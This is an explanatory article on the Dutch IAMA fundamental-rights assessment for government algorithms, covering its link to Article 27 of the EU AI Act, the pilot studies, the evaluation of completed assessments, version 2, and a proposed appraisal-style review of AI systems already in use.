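Article 27 of the AI Act creates a firmer obligation by requiring public bodies and some companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk AI system. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect and what harm it could do. They must also explain how people will supervise it and what they will do if something goes wrong. Icons in version 2 of the IAMA mark the questions that cover these requirements. In the IAMA, a public body also decides whether an infringement is justified and looks for alternatives, which Article 27 does not explicitly require.

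The duty was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 27 is in the same section of the Act as these duties, so it was almost certainly postponed too. The 2028 date is for AI in regulated products, which Article 27 does not cover, so public bodies probably have until December 2027.

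The EU's AI Office also has to produce a template for the assessment. When the Interior Ministry wrote *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* in 2026, it was still waiting for the template and expected it in the middle of that year. The ministry plans an online form that combines the IAMA with the DPIA and the EU template where possible, so that officials do not have to repeat work. A completed IAMA covers the content that Article 27 requires, but it may not replace the EU template.

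The AI Act does not mention the IAMA. Some of Muis's speaker biographies say that the Act "includes" it, which is wrong if it means that the Act prescribes the tool. It is less clear whether the IAMA influenced the Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not require users of AI to assess fundamental rights. Muis and Schäfer presented the IAMA at the European Parliament in 2022. Parliament added such a requirement to its negotiating position in June 2023.

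There is no direct evidence that the Dutch tool changed the text. The timing is consistent with such an influence, and the presentation gave Parliament a working example of an assessment, but civil society organisations were also campaigning for the same duty. Article 27 clearly influenced the IAMA, which Gerards, Muis and their co-authors revised to meet the article's requirements.

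## What use of the assessment has shown

While parliament was calling for a mandatory IAMA, many public bodies had never heard of it. In 2023 the Interior Ministry paid for pilots to encourage its use and collect feedback on version 1. The ministry commissioned Data School and Rijks ICT Gilde, its group of technology specialists who work for other parts of government, to guide the participants.

### Fifteen pilots

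*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots, held mainly in 2023. Data School guided eight and Rijks ICT Gilde seven, one of which was still unfinished when the report came out in June 2024. The organisers first approached only municipalities. Too few applied, so they admitted other public bodies, but they still had trouble filling the places. Seven municipalities took part, one of them with two algorithms. The other participants included the tax authority, the Education Inspectorate, the military police and two provinces.

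Some organisations had no staff to spare until 2024, and others found a suitable algorithm but lacked support from colleagues. Several wanted to take part but could not tell whether their technology counted as an algorithm or whether it affected a fundamental right. The IAMA is partly meant to establish whether a fundamental right is affected, but nobody wants to complete the whole questionnaire only to learn that it was unnecessary. All the participants therefore asked for a quick scan that would tell them beforehand whether they needed the full assessment.

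The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days. Teams spent four hours on parts 1 to 3 and one hour on part 4, which contains the human rights questions. Five hours was ample for many cases but too short for others, especially when the team still had choices to make about the algorithm. Rijks ICT Gilde warned applicants in its intake form that they would not complete a full, in-depth IAMA during the pilot. The pilots are therefore better evidence of how people respond to the tool than of how well it assesses an algorithm.

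Groups ranged from three to twenty people. In the largest, a few participants did the talking, while people who knew little about the project slowed the discussion by arguing about the meaning of words. Groups limited to people who could answer the questions had nobody to challenge the answers. Data School and Rijks ICT Gilde disagreed about the ideal size, though their joint report suggests four to eight.

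Timing was harder to get right. Almost all participants brought an algorithm that was already finished or in use, so they discussed choices that developers had made weeks or months before. But an outside developer warned that starting early creates a "catch-22", because too little is known about the system then to answer the questions properly. Outside developers also found the sessions long and said they would have to charge the client for their time.

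### What participants thought

Participants who had doubted the value of the sessions were "always positively surprised" afterwards, according to Straatman and colleagues. They liked hearing how colleagues from other disciplines had made decisions, and said they better understood why fundamental rights mattered. In *FRAIA in Action*, an interview about the pilots published by the Dutch government, Giulia Bössenecker of Rijks ICT Gilde said that employees working on the same algorithm often knew little about each other's fields.

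They also complained that the process took a lot of time and that it was hard to find dates when everyone could attend. Some questions seemed irrelevant or open to several readings, and many overlapped with those in the DPIA. Participants often did not know when an answer was good enough. That depends on the document's purpose, which some organisations had not decided before they began. An explanation for citizens, for example, needs more background than notes for the project team.

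In some pilots, the algorithm infringed no fundamental right but raised other ethical problems serious enough that the team took the case back to the people responsible. Questions about rights do not automatically reveal such problems, so the moderator has to allow discussion of them.

The report's recommendations fall into seven groups:

| Subject | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Before starting | Use the IAMA only for high-risk algorithms, develop a quick scan, and agree who owns the document and what it is for |
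| Sessions | Meet in person, with neither too many nor too few people |
| Moderation | Appoint a moderator with no stake in the project, and consider a government-wide pool of moderators for small organisations |
| Form and content | Make ambiguous questions more specific and integrate the IAMA with the DPIA |
| Afterwards | Keep the document where everyone involved can find it, and update it as the project changes |
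| Sharing knowledge | Set up a community of users, and find out whether municipalities with the same algorithm can reuse each other's answers |
| Law and policy | Use terms consistently and find out how far the IAMA can meet the AI Act's requirements |

### Moderating a session

Straatman and colleagues consider the moderator crucial. An outsider can ask basic questions about things the team takes for granted, postpone an unproductive discussion and resist pressure to agree with the group. The moderator can come from the same organisation but should not be the project manager. The report also advises against doing everything in one day, because discussions can get heated and people need time to calm down. A gap of one or two weeks between sessions is long enough for this and short enough for participants to remember what they discussed.

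Data School says its role is to guide the process without interfering in the answers. It made an exception for part 4, where in some pilots the moderators studied the case beforehand to make sure the group identified the right fundamental rights. This was sensible, but it makes the pilots a poor test of how organisations would manage alone. Several of the organisations said afterwards that they would still need help, for instance with judging how serious an infringement was.

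In *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector*, an academic article for people who run such assessments, Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst (2025) draw on the same pilots. They call for an informal community where practitioners can exchange practical advice, so that decisions about algorithms are well informed and well documented. Data School promoted the article as a source of do's and don'ts for moderators and told organisations to "stop waiting for Brussels". That advice became more relevant when the EU later postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

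### The makers as judges

Data School helped write the IAMA, guided more than half of the pilots and co-wrote the report on them. Rijks ICT Gilde belongs to the ministry that commissioned the tool. The organisations that ran the sessions also collected the feedback, sometimes immediately after the last session, when participants may have been reluctant to criticise the people who had just helped them. Some participants were also potential customers for Data School's IAMA moderator course.

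The findings may still be right, and the report includes a good deal of criticism. It also acknowledges that volunteers were probably well disposed towards the IAMA and unlikely to bring their most controversial algorithms. But "always positively surprised" is too strong, because the report gives no figures for how many participants changed their minds, and a footnote mentions pilots in which only the person who had signed up the organisation was enthusiastic.

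The report also contains little about results. Data School usually did not have access to the completed questionnaires because it considered their content a matter for the organisation. So it could judge the discussions but not the quality of the assessments they produced.

### Ten completed assessments

Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, examined completed questionnaires for the Interior Ministry. The ministry invited dozens of organisations to take part. Five responded, supplying ten IAMAs on algorithms from simple decision trees to generative AI, and six privacy assessments, such as DPIAs. The ministry did not see any of the documents.

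The evaluators assessed 570 answers from the ten documents. They rated an answer "complete" if it covered every element of the question and gave reasons, "sufficient" if it covered the main elements without much support, and "incomplete" if it was missing, irrelevant or too vague. They used "other" mostly for text they could not read, because some organisations had saved the form as a flat PDF that cut off long answers.

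| Part of version 1 | Questions | Incomplete | Sufficient | Complete | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why? | 8 | 27% | 14% | 54% | 5% |
| 2. What? | 23 | 39% | 18% | 37% | 7% |
| 3. How? | 19 | 18% | 19% | 57% | 6% |
| 4. Human rights | 7 | 35% | 11% | 46% | 7% |

On average, weighted by the number of questions, about 30% of answers were incomplete. Four of the ten IAMAs were of high quality, with full and well-argued answers to most questions. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords.

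In three of the ten, it was unclear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. This undermines the later parts, which judge the algorithm against its goal. Four did not adequately explain the legal basis, and six did not explain who would be responsible once the algorithm was finished.

Part 2 scored worst partly because its questions repeated each other and teams skipped some of them. Teams also interpreted the questions differently. When asked about bias, some described the quality of their data, as if accurate data could not be biased. Others listed the indicators they used or discussed discrimination. Some answered questions about substance by describing procedure, such as who checks the data instead of what the check found. In part 3, several teams answered "very open" when asked how open they could be about the algorithm. Many planned to inform the public through an entry in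 the national algorithm register, without considering how the people affected would hear about it.

In the best answers in part 4, teams named each right, linked it to a specific law and considered it from the point of view of the people affected. They gave evidence that the algorithm would work and looked at alternatives, including ones without technology. In weaker answers, teams argued only that the algorithm was better than the old way of working, which does not show that the algorithm achieves its goal. Teams most often fell short on necessity, because they had not looked for alternatives or ways to reduce the harm.

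Many answers took the organisation's viewpoint instead of the citizen's. Interviewees said that in discussions of part 4, people soon argued from their own position and sometimes focused more readily on the rights the algorithm would benefit. A mixed group had worked reasonably well for the earlier parts but was less useful here. This is a serious problem because the tool relies on discussion to correct one-sided judgements. A lawyer, a data scientist and a manager bring different expertise, but all work for the organisation that wants the algorithm.

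The privacy assessments were much more consistent, ranging from reasonable to excellent. An organisation could write a thorough privacy assessment and still rush through its IAMA, so lack of diligence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Privacy officers can consult guidance from the data protection authorities, but there is little comparable guidance on weighing other rights. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist.

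The study covered only ten documents from five organisations that volunteered, which is too few to show how good IAMAs are in general, and organisations proud of their work may be more willing to share it. The evaluators judged only whether answers addressed the questions and were consistent with each other, so a complete answer could still be wrong about the algorithm. They also gave credit for information that appeared only in a privacy assessment, which raised the scores for part 2 above what the IAMAs alone would justify.

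### A good discussion and a poor document

All five organisations said that the IAMA had started ethical discussions, which had hardly taken place before, and had made staff more aware of what algorithms can do. Blijden and colleagues conclude that a patchy document can give a misleading picture of a useful process. An excellent document can mislead too, since one specialist can write it in an organisation where nobody else thinks about the subject. They also see some value in slowness and friction, and warn that too much emphasis on efficiency could reduce joint reflection.

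This argument is a fair defence of the IAMA as a way to educate officials, but a much weaker one of the IAMA as a safeguard. Unless officials record their discussion, a citizen cannot consult it later to find out why a municipality considered an algorithm acceptable. Article 27 of the AI Act also requires specific information about risks and supervision, which an unrecorded discussion does not provide.

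Four of the five organisations had appointed a moderator to guide the process, and three of them had hired an outsider. Yet the evaluators could not consistently link this help to better answers, because it mostly concerned running the sessions. This is consistent with the pilots, where participants valued moderators for keeping the discussion on track. The finding suggests that teams also need someone who understands fundamental rights well enough to tell them when an answer is poor.

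The most important result of an IAMA would be a change to an algorithm. The evaluators asked whether an IAMA had ever led an organisation to conclude that it could not use an algorithm, but their report does not include the answers. Straatman and colleagues quote a participant who said the process had revealed issues the organisation needed to act on, without saying what the organisation did. Neither study counts the algorithms that public bodies changed or abandoned.

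An IAMA's effect depends partly on who has to respond to it. Blijden and colleagues found that some people did not know who they were writing the document for or how it would inform a decision. In the interview about the pilots, Straatman praised Rotterdam, which does a short scan of every algorithm to decide whether it needs an IAMA and has someone sign off on the results and answer for them. She said that the IAMA remained a one-off exercise in many other organisations.

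### Does version 2 solve these problems?

Version 2 came out after Blijden and colleagues had finished their draft, so their findings apply only to version 1. Data School was already revising the assessment during the study. Where version 2 meets the study's recommendations, the earlier pilots are probably the main reason.

They recommend a shorter IAMA with clearer questions and more emphasis on part 4. Version 2 only partly follows this advice. It has more questions than version 1, although it replaces the repetitive structure of part 2. The explanations are now in a separate guide. Straatman had raised this option in the interview because they took up about three quarters of the original 95 pages. Part 4 takes teams through the human rights questions in smaller steps. This should make missing arguments easier to spot, but it also takes more time, and part 4 got only an hour in the pilots.

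The evaluators also want a "pre-IAMA", a short test of whether and when an organisation needs the full assessment. For example, they say an IAMA may be unnecessary for simple rules that the legislature has already weighed against fundamental rights. Version 2 of the IAMA gives some guidance on this by describing the kinds of algorithm it is meant for. The pre-IAMA would also cover how much time to set aside, how to combine the work with a DPIA and which other tool to use if an IAMA is unnecessary.

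Finally, they urge the ministry to build up knowledge of human rights through guidelines, sample answers and a safe setting for sharing experience. The guide to version 2 supplies some of this knowledge. But organisations are reluctant to show each other their IAMAs, some of which contain confidential information, and a better questionnaire will not change that. Involving citizens also remains optional, so the organisation's viewpoint can still dominate.

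### Reviewing algorithms in use

Utrecht University lists a Human Rights Day interview with Muis, dated 9 December 2024, whose headline translates as "With digital technology, think of digital rights first". In practice, organisations often consider these rights last, and most of those that Blijden and colleagues interviewed said the IAMA suited algorithms still in development better than those already in use. Assessing an algorithm already in use felt like "overdue maintenance". The participants had not helped build the algorithm and found it hard to explain why the organisation had wanted it.

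Muis has also led a project on a separate method for systems in use. Utrecht University announced it as a "performance review" for AI. Muis compares existing tests to a job interview, which establishes whether a system is suitable before an organisation starts using it. Her team found that afterwards nobody systematically checked how it was doing. Their review has four groups of questions, modelled on a staff appraisal:

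1. **Tasks:** What does the system do, and have its tasks or its code changed?
2. **Performance:** Has it made mistakes, and does it do as well as the organisation expected?
3. **Organisation:** Who is responsible for it, and what did the organisation do about problems found in the previous review?
4. **Development:** Could the organisation improve the system, or has a better method become available?

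Such a review could have helped with the violence detection cameras in the Dutch city centre, where officers lost confidence in the alarms, a problem that could only be discovered through use. A review after three months, for example, would have recorded the problem and named someone to deal with it. At the next review, the municipality would have had to explain what it had done.

In *AI auditing through performance appraisals*, Kamphorst, Muis and colleagues (2025) draw on their work with two Dutch supervisory authorities, one for digital infrastructure and one for food and consumer products, which also helped fund the research. They conclude from this experience that AI systems urgently need regular documentation. They therefore propose that organisations keep a record of each system, similar to an employee's personnel file, and assess the system using the procedures and skills they already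 have for appraising staff. An inspector could then follow a system's history over several years instead of relying on a single test.

The practical argument is good, because organisations are more likely to keep up a routine they already know, and the questions about responsibility and follow-up address weaknesses that Blijden and colleagues found in completed IAMAs. But Utrecht University's announcement overstates the novelty when it describes a gap in both research and practice. Kamphorst and colleagues themselves note that many auditing tools are already on the market. They consider auditing underdeveloped as a regular practice.

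The comparison with employees also has limits. A manager can ask an employee to explain a mistake, but an AI system's account of its own errors may be unreliable, so the reviewer needs logs, complaints and test results. A supplier can also change a system overnight, so an annual appraisal is too infrequent unless every major update triggers a new one. An organisation that reviews its own system has the same reason to be lenient as a team completing an IAMA. Involving supervisory authorities could help if they read the files and act on them. The idea is still unproven, and Kamphorst and colleagues invite others to examine whether it is viable.
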